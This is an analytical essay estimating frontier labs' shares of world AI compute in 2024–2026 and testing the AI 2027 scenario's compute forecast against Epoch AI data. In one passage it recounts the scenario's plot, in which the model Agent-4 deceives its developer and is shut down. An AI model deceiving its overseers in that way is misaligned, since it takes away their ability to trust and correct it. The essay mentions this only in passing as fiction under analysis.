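OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. The world's grew about threefold in 2025, so OpenAI's share rose that year. The table below gives shares of compute sold, which was 6.7 million H100e at the end of 2024. Shares of working compute would be higher in both years.

| Laboratory | Share of compute sold, end of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth in compute during 2025 |
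|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5.7% | 8.7% | 4.5× |
| Google DeepMind | 6.3% | 7.9% | 3.8× |
| Anthropic | 3.1% | 6.0% | 5.7× |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 3.7% | 5.0% | 4.0× |
| SpaceXAI | 3.0% | 3.1% | 3.0× |
| All five | 21.9% | 30.6% | 4.2× |

DeepMind ranks first at the end of 2024 on these figures, so the leader may have changed during 2025. But the 2024 estimate for DeepMind is very uncertain, and Epoch AI calls the assumption behind it "a fairly unprincipled guess". The probability that DeepMind was ahead of OpenAI is a little under 60%.

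OpenAI's share at the end of 2023 was probably around 5%, if about 2 million H100e had been sold worldwide by then. Rounding in OpenAI's power figure for that year could alone put the share anywhere from about 4% to 6%, so we can't tell whether it rose during 2024. The compute capacity added worldwide each quarter grew unusually fast in 2023, about sixfold, compared with about 2.5-fold a year since, according to Epoch AI.

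The rise in OpenAI's share in 2025 depends on how we estimate its compute. Estimates based on its cloud bills show its share of compute sold rising only from 7.6% to 8.2%. The power-based estimates are better evidence, especially for 2024, so the share most likely did rise, though perhaps by less than the three percentage points in the table.

The five laboratories' combined share rose by almost nine percentage points. Each laboratory's central estimate grew at least as fast as the world total, so the rise doesn't depend on any single laboratory. The rise suggests that frontier developers were taking capacity that would otherwise have gone to other users of AI.

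### Spending and prices in 2026

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 bill. Epoch AI infers that OpenAI's compute would more than triple, because new chips do more work per dollar.

That inference has become weaker, because the price of renting compute went up. Epoch AI reported in May that prices per GPU-hour had risen by about 30% during the year. Later, *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* put spot prices, which customers pay without a long contract, 40% above their February level. Large blocks of capacity can cost much more. Google's rental of 110,000 SpaceX chips, presumably Blackwells, costs $920 million a month. With about 730 hours in a month, the price is

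$920 million ÷ (110,000 × 2.53 × 730) ≈ $4.50 per H100e-hour,

nearly three times the $1.60 that OpenAI seems to have paid on average at the end of 2025. A laboratory that tripled its spending at such prices would add little compute. OpenAI's long contracts should protect it from most of the increase, but nobody outside the company knows how much of the $50 billion goes on newer deals.

Anthropic's spending grew faster. It spent $7.3 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, according to its prospectus, as reported in Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. This is a little more than the $6.8 billion the press had reported for cloud computing, and slightly narrows the gap between Anthropic's spending and its estimated power. Anthropic then spent almost $9 billion in the first half of 2026 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone. You finds that Anthropic's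 compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

OpenAI was probably still spending more than Anthropic. If OpenAI's spending has risen smoothly from its rate at the end of 2025 and reaches $50 billion for the year, it spent about $14 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic's $10 billion would be about 70% of that, up from about half at the end of 2025. However, Anthropic bought some of its capacity at high short-term prices, so it may have closed less of the gap in compute than in dollars.

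### Compute that changed hands

Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1, which began in May 2026, covers about 280,000 H100e. That is more than the gap between OpenAI's and DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025. The original deal covered Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month.

The arrangement has since grown to about $3.1 billion a month, into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. If Anthropic pays the same rate as Google, that would rent about 940,000 H100e. If the $1.25 billion had paid for Colossus 1 alone, the rate would have been higher, and $3.1 billion would rent about 700,000 H100e. Either amount is more than half the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Some of the rented compute may not be running yet, because SpaceX is still expanding Colossus 2.

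The lease has reduced the compute available to SpaceXAI. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e at the two Colossus sites by mid-2026, and Epoch AI estimates that around 1.1 million remained for its own laboratory after the transfer of Colossus 1. Google's rental takes about 280,000 more from October, and a smaller deal with the start-up Reflection AI reduces the total further. These transfers may be temporary. From early 2027 Anthropic can leave its agreement with 90 days' notice, so a large block of compute could return to SpaceX within a few months.

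### Contracted and working capacity

Most of the large capacity figures companies announced in 2026 include data centres that were not yet running. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of 10 GW in the United States years early. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* points out that OpenAI had contracted 3 GW of that within the previous 90 days. New data centres take much longer than that to build. Using 10 GW as OpenAI's capacity would make its share several times too large.

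*How AI is powered* (2026), from Better Data Center Project, reports that Anthropic had contracted 15 GW by October 2026, of which between 5.9 and 9.6 GW was at specific sites. It projects that the capacity at those sites will be online in 2028. Dollar commitments extend even further into the future. Anthropic's amended filing lists about $895 billion in commitments, but only about $70 billion falls due within 12 months, Hindustan Times reports.

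Forecasts of working capacity are more useful. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter issue that draws on reporting by The Information, also puts Anthropic at 5 GW in 2026 and at 9.5 GW in 2027. *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad* (Tangermann) describes an earlier memo in which OpenAI forecast that Anthropic would reach only 7 to 8 GW by the end of 2027. OpenAI was arguing for its own advantage in that memo, which is a reason to prefer the later figure of 9.5 GW.

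Both companies could miss these forecasts. OpenAI added 1.3 GW in 2025 and would have to add more than 3 GW in 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reports that the two were looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts because their gigawatt projects were running late. A single gigawatt would require more than 30 such sites. A lack of money seems less likely to hold Anthropic back, since Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

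If OpenAI does reach 5 to 6 GW, and the new capacity consists of Blackwell chips at about 1,210 H100e per megawatt, it will have 5.4 to 6.6 million H100e. For the world total, we can start from Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, which gives growth of about 2.5-fold a year in the compute sold each quarter. Vendors sold about 9.3 million H100e in the first three quarters of 2025. With a one-quarter lag, the working total at the end of 2026 would be

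20 million + 2.5 × 9.3 million ≈ 43 million H100e,

and OpenAI's share would be about 13 to 15%. That would be another rise, but a modest one. The world may also have grown faster than this assumes. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* reports that capital spending by the five hyperscalers was 118% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, whereas Epoch AI's projection in May assumed growth of about 70%. Faster growth in the world total would lower OpenAI's share.

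### Whether the lead has changed

Anthropic has a serious chance of catching up with OpenAI by the end of 2026. Colossus 1 and an expansion of Amazon's Indiana campus added about 480,000 H100e in the first half of the year. These alone would have brought Anthropic to about 1.7 million H100e, close to OpenAI's total six months earlier. At 5 GW, Anthropic would have roughly 5 million H100e, depending on its mix of chips. That is only slightly below the bottom of the range for OpenAI.

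DeepMind's compute is harder to estimate. Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to about 1 million H100e in the second quarter of 2026 and 2 million in the third. If Google kept all 3 million, its fleet would grow to about 8 million H100e, and DeepMind would have 3.7 million at the end of 2026 if its share of the fleet stayed at last year's 46%. This estimate could be too low because it leaves out first-quarter TPUs and all of Google's 2026 purchases from Nvidia, or too high because some of the TPUs went to Anthropic. Google could also have raised or lowered DeepMind's share.

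OpenAI is still the most likely leader, mainly because it started ahead of Anthropic and planned to spend more. But its lead has probably shrunk since the end of 2025, and a few months' delay at one or two large sites could put Anthropic ahead.

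## The shares that scenario forecasts give the leader

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute reaches about a fifth during 2027. In one of the scenario's two endings, the US government then raises it to half by transferring chips from OpenBrain's rivals. The estimate of a fifth comes from Dean's forecast, which shows the calculation. The rise to half is a plot event, supported only by an argument about what a frightened government might do.

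### World compute in the forecast

Dean expects the world's stock of AI compute to grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027, or about 2.25-fold a year. This growth has two sources. Chips do about 1.35 times as much arithmetic each year for the same area of silicon, and the industry makes about 1.65 times as much chip area:

1.35 × 1.65 ≈ 2.2.

The 1.65 figure is based on two bottlenecks, packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Dean expects the raw capacity for each to double every year, then divides that growth by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. Processor factories should not be a limit before 2028, since AI chips took up at most 3% of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the main manufacturer, in 2023. From 2028, they would slow growth in chip output to about 1.25-fold a year.

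The forecast is that the industry will make the equivalent of 25 million H100-sized chips in 2027, each 2.4 times as fast as an H100. That adds 60 million H100e to a total stock of 40 million at the end of 2026. A developer's share at the end of 2027 would therefore depend mostly on how many of that year's chips it got. To go from roughly 6 million H100e to 20 million, the leader would need 14 million of the 60 million, or 23%.

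### The leader's path from 5% to a fifth

The forecast starts from an estimate of OpenAI's share in December 2024. Judging by its reported costs, OpenAI rented an average of about 250,000 H100s during that year, and Dean assumes the number had grown to 460,000 by December. That is 5.4% of a world stock of 8.5 million.

The forecast then gives a share for the period when OpenBrain trains each of its models. Multiplying each share by the world stock of compute gives the leader's compute.

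| Model | Training period | World compute (million H100e) | Leader's share | Leader's compute (million H100e) | Part used for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | Oct 2024 – May 2025 | 10 | 6% | 0.6 | 40% |
| Agent-1 | Jul 2025 – Feb 2026 | 18 | 9% | 1.6 | 40% |
| Agent-2 | Apr 2026 – Mar 2027 | 38 | 14% | 5.3 | 36% |
| Agent-3 | Mar – Aug 2027 | 60 | 16% | 9.6 | 24% |
| Agent-4 | Aug – Dec 2027 | 80 | 18% | 14.4 | 20% |

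If the leader's share grows 1.5-fold a year while the world's stock grows 2.25-fold, the leader's compute grows

1.5 × 2.25 ≈ 3.4-fold a year,

or about 39-fold in three years. Dean rounds this to 40, with a factor of about 10 from the world's growth and 4 from the rising share. With a constant share of 5%, the leader would have 5 million H100e at the end of 2027. The forecast gives it 15 to 20 million.

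If the leader's share grew 1.5-fold a year, it would go from 20% to 100% in four years, while factory limits slowed the growth of world compute. So the forecast implies that 2025 to 2027 would be an unusually fast period for the leader.

The leader's share is similar when measured by power. Dean expects the leader to use about 10 GW in December 2027, or 17% of the roughly 60 GW used by AI data centres worldwide. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is "low double-digit" gigawatts, so 10 GW is not unreasonably high.

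The forecast is less about one dominant company than the story suggests. Its summary gives a share of 15 to 20% to the "largest two or three" developers, and according to a footnote, projections for the leading company can be read as covering the top one to three.

### What the leader uses and what it owns

To show how the world's compute might be divided, Dean supposes that OpenAI is still the leader at the end of 2027. For Google, Meta and China, the shares of use below count only frontier AI work, not advertising or recommender systems.

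| Company or region | Share of use, end of 2024 | Share of use, end of 2027 | Share owned, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (as the leader) | 5% | 20% | 6% |
| Google | 6% | 16% | 18% |
| xAI | 2% | 12% | 9% |
| China | 2–3% | 12% | 8% (four largest companies) |
| Anthropic | 4% | 11% | |
| Meta | 4% | 6% | 9% |
| Microsoft | | | 18% |
| Amazon | | | 18% |
| Rest of the US | 23% | 11% | 9% |
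| Rest of the world | 18% | 11% | 5% |

The five American laboratories' combined share of the world's compute rises from 21% to 65% in the forecast. This is a bigger change than the leader's rise, and most of the forecast concentration comes from frontier developers as a group gaining share from everyone else. Google's laboratory ends with four fifths as much compute as the leader.

The leader owns only 6%. Dean expects it to start building its own data centres in late 2026, when its revenue reaches a rate of $50 billion a year, and to spend about $90 billion on them. At the forecast's cost for 2027, that buys

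$90 billion ÷ $15,000 per H100e = 6 million H100e.

If the leader uses 15 to 20 million H100e, it rents 9 to 14 million of them, or 60 to 70%. Its position would then depend on Microsoft and other cloud companies continuing to rent to it, although several have their own models to run. This hardly comes up in the story. Kokotajlo and Lifland mention in a footnote that OpenBrain gets its 20% "in collaboration with a large cloud compute provider", but the provider never uses its position to bargain.

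### Why compute would concentrate

Dean's main reason is revenue. The leader's sales grow from $4 billion in 2024 to $140 billion in 2027, as companies start paying for AI systems that do the work of remote employees, and its compute bill grows to about $100 billion. Investors build ahead of this demand. Microsoft expands for OpenAI, raising its share of the world's compute from 13% to 18%, and Amazon expands partly for Anthropic. Smaller cloud companies have somewhat less reason to build as fast, so their customers end up with a smaller share of the total.

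Google's laboratory gets its larger share in a different way. The company's part of the world's compute falls from 21% to 18%, but the fraction it devotes to frontier AI rises from about 30% to 90%:

21% × 0.3 ≈ 6%, and 18% × 0.9 ≈ 16%.

The 90% figure leaves a tenth of Google's chips for advertising, YouTube and everything else the company does with AI. Google's cloud business used about half of its chips in 2025, so I find 90% hard to believe unless most cloud customers were by then paying to use Gemini. In the scenario, Meta makes a similar change, from about 30% to 80%.

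The forecast also relies on falling prices. In its table of the leader's spending, $12.5 billion pays for an average of 1 million H100e in 2025, and $30 billion pays for 4 million in 2026. The cost of each H100e therefore drops from $12,500 a year to $7,500. If it stayed at $12,500, $30 billion would pay for only 2.4 million, and unless the leader raised more money, its share in 2026 would be 40% smaller than forecast.

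Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, has also given more general reasons to expect concentration. A reader of the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario, objected that models kept overtaking one another and that the field was becoming more diverse. Kokotajlo replied that AI has strong returns to scale and that competition will become more winner-take-all once AI systems speed up AI research, because small outfits won't be able to compete with giant data centres. For that reason, the group's war games usually have one leading company and a handful of close followers.

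Returns to scale are a good reason to expect small developers to fall behind, but they don't explain why one large developer would pull ahead of another with nearly as many chips. Dean attributes that to a compounding lead, in which better models bring in revenue for more compute and also do research that produces still better models. The forecast calls this "a relatively high point of uncertainty".

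Dean labels the chapters on chip production and on who gets the chips "uncertain but informed", and the chapter on how the leader divides its compute among tasks "a best guess not an informed forecast". Dean also describes the chip chapters as relatively independent of the scenario, but they still depend on it in part. In 2027, the leader's own data centres contain chips that its AI systems help to design, and much of its revenue comes from AI employees that did not exist when the forecast appeared. The shares for 2025 and 2026 can be read as an ordinary market forecast, but those for late 2027 depend partly on the rapid progress that the scenario describes.

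### Figures that conflict

According to Dean, xAI uses all the compute it owns, yet at the end of 2027 it owns 9% of the world's compute and uses 12%. Nothing in the forecast indicates that xAI rents the difference. The ownership shares add up to exactly 100%, but the shares of use add up to about 104% when we include the chips that Google, Meta and China use for other work. Replacing xAI's 12% with 9% brings that total close to 100%, so xAI's share of use is probably 9%. The five American laboratories' combined share would then be 62%.

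The growth rate of the leader's share also varies, from 1.5-fold a year in the summary to 1.4-fold in the chapter on training runs. Starting from 5% at the end of 2024, the share would reach 17% after three years at the first rate and 14% at the second. The range of 15 to 20% covers most of this disagreement, but reaching 20% would take growth of almost 1.6-fold a year, which is faster than either stated rate.

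The step for 2025 has a more serious problem. Dean estimates purchases by taking each company's announced capital spending, guessing how much will go on AI servers, and dividing by a price per H100e. For Microsoft, 70% of $80 billion is $56 billion, which buys 2.4 million H100e at about $23,000 each. The same method gives Amazon and Google 2.2 million each, Meta 1.6 million and xAI 1.3 million. Together these five would buy 9.7 million H100e, or 88% of the forecast world production of 11 million that year, up from 65% in 2024. Only 1.3 million would remain for China, Oracle, CoreWeave and every other buyer. Either the forecast's world production for 2025 is too low or its estimates of the five companies' purchases are too high.

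The story doesn't always use the forecast's numbers either. Kokotajlo and Lifland give OpenBrain 2.5 million H100s in late 2025, which would be 14% of the forecast's world stock, while the forecast gives the leader 1.6 million, or 9%. A panel for 2026 in *AI 2027* shows OpenBrain drawing 6 GW out of a world total of 38 GW, but the forecast's total for that year is 29 GW. In a summary, the AI Futures Project describes China's central computing site, with 10% of the world's compute, as similar to a single top American laboratory, at a time when the forecast gives the leader 14%.

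One of these slips affects the plot. When OpenBrain trains Agent-4 in September 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland credit the project with 100 million H100e. That is the forecast for the entire world at the end of the year. They say the training takes 4 × 10²⁸ operations and occupies a large part of OpenBrain's chips for about three weeks. On the forecast's figures, OpenBrain has about 14.4 million H100e. At the 40% utilisation that the note assumes, the training would take

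4 × 10²⁸ ÷ (14.4 million × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 7 million seconds,

or 80 days, even if OpenBrain stopped everything else. Since the story has research advancing by a year every week at that point, a delay of two months would matter a great deal.

### From a share to training runs, experiments and copies

The leader's share enters the scenario as one factor in a multiplication. For Agent-1, the leader has 9% of 18 million H100e and uses 40% of that for training, which is about 650,000 H100e. Eight months is about 21 million seconds. If the chips achieve 30% of their peak speed, as Dean assumes for the leader's overall compute budget, the run comes to

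650,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 21 million ≈ 4 × 10²⁷ operations,

which matches the figure in the forecast and is about 200 times the compute that trained GPT-4. With half the share, OpenBrain would need sixteen months for the same run, or would have to take chips away from its other work.

Compute for experiments grows even more, because experiments also get a growing share of the leader's compute. In 2024 they use 4% of an average of 250,000 H100e, or 10,000. In the last quarter of 2027 they use 35% of 15 million, or more than 5 million. This increase is roughly 500-fold because the leader has 60 times as much compute and decides to spend 9 times as large a share of it on experiments.

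Running AI researchers takes only about 6% of OpenBrain's compute, since chips for experiments are the scarcer resource. In early 2027, 6% is about 400,000 H100e, in the form of 4,000 specialised chips that OpenBrain has designed for running models. Each has 17.8 terabytes of memory. A model with 10 trillion parameters takes up 5 terabytes if the chip stores each parameter in 4 bits. Another 11 terabytes can hold the working notes of about 440 copies of the model, and the rest is for miscellaneous uses. To write one token for every copy, the chip has to move about 16 terabytes of data. It can move 720 terabytes a second, so each copy writes

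720 ÷ 16 = 45 tokens a second.

A thousand such chips would run 440,000 copies at that speed. OpenBrain could instead spread each instance of the model over ten chips and have it serve ten copies. The copies would then write at about 1,350 tokens a second, but the thousand chips would support only 1,000 copies.

Dean chooses a point in between, with 300,000 copies running at 230 tokens a second in the first quarter of 2027 and 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second in the last. The forecast's own summary gives a million copies at the end of the year, and the story gives 200,000 in March and 300,000 in September. None of these counts deserves much weight, but in each, the number of copies for a given model and speed is proportional to the compute that runs them.

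### Why a fifth is enough to lead

*AI 2027* forecasts that in August 2027 OpenBrain will have 20% of the world's compute and all American companies, including OpenBrain, will have 70%. OpenBrain's American rivals together would therefore have two and a half times as much compute as OpenBrain. They are still behind because they compete with one another, so none of them can use all of that compute for a single research programme.

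Compute can't account for the whole gap, however. If the rivals' shares resemble Dean's split for the end of the year, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's compute and the second-largest laboratory has 16%. That 25% advantage is modest, and real laboratories have had larger ones without leaving their competitors behind. Yet in July the trailing American companies are only approaching the automated coder that OpenBrain had in January.

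Most of that six-month lead must come from OpenBrain's software. OpenBrain automates its research first, and each improved model then speeds up work on the next. By June it is making about a year's worth of ordinary algorithmic progress every month. At that rate, a competitor that starts a few months late is years of ordinary progress behind, even with almost as many chips.

Compute matters more in the contest with China. DeepCent, the scenario's leading Chinese developer, has about 10% of the world's compute, half of OpenBrain's share. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2 (the trained model's parameters), which briefly gives DeepCent nearly the same software as OpenBrain. But by August DeepCent is progressing at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it lacks chips. In the scenario, AI systems speed up DeepCent's research tenfold and OpenBrain's twenty-five-fold.

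In the scenario, a given share of compute also becomes more valuable as AI automates research. By September, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4 that think about 50 times as fast as people, but algorithmic progress is only about 50 times faster than normal because the copies have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

A 20% share is therefore not a threshold. A developer with 15% of the world's compute could end up in OpenBrain's position if it automated its research first, and a developer with 20% and ordinary research methods might be only slightly ahead of the next one. Finding that a real company has reached the forecast's share would confirm one input to the scenario, but it would be weak evidence that the rest was coming true.

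### Moving rivals' chips to OpenBrain

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's share reaches 50% only if the government intervenes. In August 2027, the White House prepares a contingency plan to take trailing companies' data centres under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise its share from 20% to 50%.

The government carries it out in the scenario's slowdown ending. OpenBrain discovers that Agent-4 has been deceiving it, shuts the model down, and spends October training a safer but less capable one, while DeepCent catches up. In November the president uses the Act to close the frontier AI projects of OpenBrain's five largest American rivals and make those companies sell it most of their compute. OpenBrain's share of world AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, which gives it five times as much as DeepCent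 in December and makes up for the software lead it lost.

The amount is roughly consistent with the rest of the scenario. The American rivals together hold about 50% of the world's compute, so OpenBrain takes three fifths of their compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that the rest, 20% of the world's compute, is scattered among small sites, runs critical services, or would be too hard to secure. OpenBrain's resulting share is the most anyone could quickly combine, so even a determined government can't get it much past half of the world's compute.

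The transfer depends on the rival companies' leaders cooperating, which is much less certain than the arithmetic. In the scenario, they accept token payments, don't sue, and get places in the merged project in return. In a note to the August plan, Kokotajlo and Lifland say it would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if those leaders resisted. They might well resist, since they would be handing over most of their companies' value just when it was growing fastest. The AI Futures Project's summary of the other ending, in which OpenBrain keeps racing, mentions no transfer. The group says it doesn't recommend either ending, and that its guesses become much less reliable after 2026.

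The forecast shares of 6, 9, 14, 16 and 18% are for a leader that competes with other companies for chips. The share jumps to 50% when a government ends that competition, so the 50% should not be treated as the next point in the forecast.

### Other scenarios

Europe 2031 is a scenario about how Europe fares as AI advances elsewhere. Its story includes a "leading US AI company", but its supporting compute forecast gives shares only for regions, not companies. Measured by electrical power, it puts Europe at about 5% of the world's AI compute in 2031, China at 15%, other countries at around 11%, and the United States at a little under 70%. The US figure is an upper limit on the share any one American developer could have using chips in the United States, but it is too high to be informative. Shares of power can also differ from shares in H100e. China's current share is about 11.5% by power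 and 5% in H100e.

*Europe 2031*'s regional forecast is still useful for assessing the leader's prospects after 2027, because it starts from the *AI 2027* projections and revises them. *AI 2027* projected that the world's AI data centres would reach 435 GW by 2030. Following newer work by the same group, *Europe 2031* forecasts about 370 GW by 2031, up from around 30 GW at the start of 2026. Capacity growth slows from 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because the industry can't get enough of the machines that print the finest circuits onto chips.

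Slower world growth would make it harder for a leader to grow by buying new chips. If the total rises by only a quarter in a year, a developer that wants to double its compute has to increase its share by 60%, and most of that increase must come at other users' expense. Growth at the leader's 3.4-fold annual rate from 2025 to 2027 would be impossible from a share of 20% even for one more year, unless it took more than half of the world's compute:

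20% × 3.4 ÷ 1.25 ≈ 54%.

Some models of how fast AI could improve itself don't need the leader's share of compute. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes two earlier ones, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE. Both estimate research progress from the compute available for experiments, the compute available for running AI researchers, and the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. These amounts determine how fast a developer's research goes, but whether it pulls ahead also depends on what its rivals have.

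## Checking the forecasts against the estimates

Dean's forecast appeared in April 2025, so estimates for December 2025 test only its first nine months. The largest companies had already announced their capital spending for the year, which made 2025 much easier to forecast than 2027. The test also isn't fully independent, because Epoch AI thanks Dean for feedback on its May 2026 article. But the main estimate for OpenAI comes from the company's own figure for its power capacity at the end of 2025, which was not available in April 2025.

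### Making the figures comparable

The units match almost exactly. Dean rates chips by "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800. Epoch AI uses the H100's 8-bit speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second, and

1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

Dean leaves out chips that score below 4,000. Applied strictly, this would exclude Nvidia's H20, which scores about 2,400, but the H20's 2024 sales add just 150,000 H100e to Epoch AI's total.

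Dean's figure for the world stock should be compared with sold compute, because it is based on chip production and does not subtract chips awaiting installation. Dean assumes that chips last about four years, whereas Epoch AI never removes old chips from its count. Without retirements, Dean's figures would add up to 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 (2 million from before 2023, then 2, 5 and 11 million produced over the next three years), rather than the published 18 million.

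Dates are harder to match because the forecast gives a single estimate for July 2025 to February 2026, a period centered on the start of November. It puts the leader at 9% of the world's compute, or 1.6 million H100e. If compute grew smoothly during 2025, OpenAI had only about 1.35 million H100e at the start of November and 1.74 million at the end of December. Its share of sold compute changed much less over those two months, from 8.1% to 8.7%. Shares are therefore easier to check than absolute amounts when a forecast's date is vague.

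Power figures need the most care because they may not all cover the same equipment. Dean expected the world's AI data centres to need 15 GW in 2025. In January 2026 The Decoder reported that the world's 15 million H100e needed "over 10 gigawatts", but that figure probably covers the chips alone. At the number of H100e per megawatt that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI, 15 million H100e would need about 17 GW, so Dean's forecast was more likely too low than too high.

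### The figures for 2025

Dean gives the leader's average compute over the year, while Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's compute at each year-end. With smooth growth between the two year-ends, OpenAI's average was

(1.743 − 0.384) ÷ ln(1.743 ÷ 0.384) ≈ 0.90 million H100e.

Growth in a straight line would give 1.06 million, so the forecast of 1 million is close on either assumption.

The forecasts in the table are Dean's, and the compute estimates come from Epoch AI's data. The forecast for the five laboratories assumes that their share grows at a steady rate between Dean's figures for 2024 and 2027.

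| Quantity | Forecast | Estimate or report |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million sold |
| World production in 2025 | 11 million H100e | 13.3 million sold |
| Growth of the world stock in 2025 | 2.1× | 3.0× |
| Leader's average compute in 2025 | 1 million H100e | 0.9 million (OpenAI) |
| Leader's share around the end of 2025 | 9% | 8.7% of sold, 10.9% of operational |
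| Five American laboratories' share, end of 2025 | about 30% | 30.6% of sold |
| Leader's compute cost in 2025 | $16 billion (elsewhere $12.5 billion) | $16.3 billion (OpenAI) |
| Chips Meta added in 2025 | 1.6 million H100e | about 1.6 million |
| Chips Google added in 2025 | 2.2 million H100e | 3.6 million |
| Chips xAI added in 2025 | 1.3 million H100e | about 0.4 million |
| China's share | about 12% of use | 5% of ownership |

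The forecast did well on the leader's compute and share. Its accuracy on cost is harder to judge because Dean gives two figures for 2025 in different tables. One is within 2% of OpenAI's reported cloud bill and the other is 23% below it, and nothing in the forecast indicates which to prefer.

Dean's forecast of the world stock was close because two errors offset each other. The forecast started from 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024, compared with the 6.7 million Epoch AI now estimates, and then assumed much slower growth than occurred. Applying the forecast growth to Epoch AI's starting figure gives about 14 million H100e for the end of 2025, which is nearly 30% too low. The growth rate matters more for later years, so the forecast of world supply is weaker than the close match at 18 million suggests.

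Dean's forecast of how the leader would divide its compute was also wrong for 2025. It put 68% toward training and internal research and 30% toward serving users. OpenAI had roughly the expected number of chips, but according to Epoch AI it split them about evenly between the two uses. It therefore used an average of about 450,000 H100e for research and training, a third less than the 680,000 in the forecast.

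The scenario's story matches the estimates less closely than its supplement does. In the story, Kokotajlo and Lifland give OpenBrain 2.5 million H100s in late 2025, above the top of Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI (2.19 million).

### Google, xAI and China

Dean expected Google's share of the world's AI compute to fall from 21% at the end of 2024 to 18% at the end of 2027, because the company already had so many chips that it would expand more slowly. But according to Epoch AI, Google's fleet grew from 1.36 million to 4.98 million H100e in 2025, which raised its share of sold compute from 20% to 25%.

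Epoch AI has revised its TPU estimates by about a million H100e before. Subtracting a million from both Google's total and the world total for 2025 would still leave Google's share at 21%, so even an error that large would leave little sign of a decline. The forecast for 2027 could still prove correct, because Google has begun selling TPUs that it would once have kept.

Dean's forecast for Amazon, by contrast, was too high. Dean expected the company to add 2.2 million H100e in 2025, about as much as it owned in total at the end of that year.

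The forecast for xAI used the company's announcement that it would spend around $30 billion on AI servers in 2025, but its compute grew by only about 400,000 H100e, less than a third of what Dean expected the money to buy. Much of the hardware arrived later. The forecast implies a total of about 1.5 million H100e at the end of 2025, and SpaceX had about 1.4 million at its two main sites by mid-2026, so construction ran roughly half a year late.

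Dean also assumed that xAI would keep using all the compute it owned. SpaceX now rents much of its compute to Anthropic and Google, so the forecast that xAI will account for 12% of compute use at the end of 2027 looks unlikely.

The figures for China in the table measure different things. Dean's 12% is a share of use, and it includes about half of the compute in countries outside the United States and China because Dean thinks Chinese companies rent or smuggle many of the chips in Malaysia and Singapore. Epoch AI's 5% covers only official purchases by Chinese companies.

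Dean's forecast is too high even when both figures measure ownership. Dean gave China's four largest technology companies 9% of the world's compute at the end of 2024 and 8% at the end of 2027, while Epoch AI gives all Chinese companies 5%. The forecast for use may be right. It put China's share at 12%, which is 2.4 million H100e out of a world total of 20 million. Official purchases account for 1.0 to 1.2 million of that. Smuggling alone could account for the remaining 1.2 to 1.4 million, since Epoch AI's range for it reaches 1.6 million, but Epoch AI (2026) has not yet estimated Chinese use directly.

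### The path to the end of 2027

If OpenAI's compute kept growing fourfold a year and the world's threefold, OpenAI's share would grow by a factor of 4/3 a year. Starting from 10.9% of operational compute, it would reach

10.9% × (4/3)² ≈ 19%

at the end of 2027, very close to the 20% that Dean gives the leader.

That agreement depends on the starting point and growth rate. Dean's denominator corresponds to sold compute, of which OpenAI had only 8.7%. The growth rate is even less certain, because OpenAI's power capacity and cloud bills imply different rates.

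| OpenAI's share at the end of 2025 | Growth in the share each year | Share at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 10.9% of operational compute | 1.33× | 19% |
| 8.7% of sold compute | 1.33× | 15% |
| 8.7% of sold compute | 1.52× (its 2025 rate, from power) | 20% |
| 8.2% of sold compute | 1.08× (its 2025 rate, from cloud bills) | 10% |

Only the last row falls outside Dean's range of 15 to 20%, and cloud bills are the weaker evidence. But two years of data can't establish a trend, as Epoch AI also warns.

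OpenAI's own plans imply a lower share. The company forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027, which Epoch AI illustrates with 12 GW. Suppose OpenAI has about 5.5 GW and 6 million H100e at the end of 2026, in the middle of the outside forecasts, and adds 6.5 GW in 2027. Blackwell chips would supply 1,210 H100e per megawatt, and the next generation, Rubin, would supply about 23% more by Dean's specifications. OpenAI would then have 14 to 16 million H100e, depending on which chips it added. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the world would have about 111 million H100e in operation, and OpenAI's share would be 12 to 14%. Reaching 20% would take more than 16 GW in total.

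OpenAI could therefore exceed the forecast for power but fall short of the forecast for share. Dean expected the leader to run 15 to 20 million H100e on only 10 GW, or 500 to 670 watts per H100e including cooling. In 2025, OpenAI's computing equipment alone needed about 1,100 watts per H100e.

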